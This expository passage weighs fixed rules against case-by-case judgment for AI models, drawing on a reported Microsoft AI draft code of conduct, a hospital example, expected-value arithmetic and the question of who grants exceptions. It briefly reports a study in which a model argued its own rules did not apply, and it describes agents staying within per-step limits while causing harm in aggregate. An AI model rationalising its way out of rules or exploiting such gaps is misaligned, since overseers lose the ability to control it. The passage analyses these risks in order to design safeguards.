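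Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) bans certain actions outright, and the company asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

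Revell reports that the draft aims for humans to keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A model that treated a ban as absolute could not justify breaking it by pointing to benefits in a hundred years or by calling the breach too small to matter.

A rule like this will sometimes block the right action. Suppose a hospital's assistant may never share a patient's records without consent, and an ambulance crew asks whether an unconscious patient has any drug allergies. Following the rule could kill the patient. The hospital can write an exception for emergencies, but it won't think of every case.

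Whether a fixed rule works better than judging case by case depends on how well the assistant can tell good exceptions from bad ones. Suppose it meets 100 cases in which there is some argument for breaking a rule. Breaking it would do 10 units of good in each of 5 cases and 2 units of harm in each of the other 95. If the assistant accepts 90% of the good exceptions and 20% of the bad ones, it does 45 units of good and 38 of harm, so judging case by case is slightly better than never breaking the rule. If it accepts 30% of the bad ones instead, the harm rises to 57 and the fixed rule is better.

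The balance also changes if one mistake can be a disaster. If each bad exception did 100 units of harm, an assistant that accepted only 1% of them would do an expected 95 units of harm, more than twice the good. Fixed rules therefore make most sense where mistakes are severe or arguments are hard to judge. They make less sense for everyday decisions about tone or length, where a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it.

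Caution can also cause harm. If the AI company's model could help doctors detect a disease earlier, some patients would suffer during a three-month test. A company that counts the harm an untested model might do should also count that suffering, over the same period and the same population. Otherwise it could justify almost any delay by imagining a large enough disaster, and an imagined disaster is as hard to check as a promise of centuries of growth.

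Rules also apply at a particular scale. "Never take more than one bean from anyone's plate" is clear and strict, but every bandit in the second raid obeyed it. A limit on what an AI agent may do in a single step would have the same weakness if thousands of agents, or one agent over thousands of steps, could cause serious harm while staying within it. The people who write the rule also need to limit the total across agents and steps, and someone has to track that total.

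They also need to decide who can grant exceptions. A model that interprets its own rules may argue that they don't apply, as happened in the study by Khursheed and colleagues. It would be safer for the model to request an exception and a person to decide. That person could rationalise too, especially if the exception would earn the company money, so the decision should go to someone who doesn't gain from it. The hospital could have a senior nurse on call to answer the ambulance crew within a minute, and later check how often the nurse said yes and what happened to the patients.
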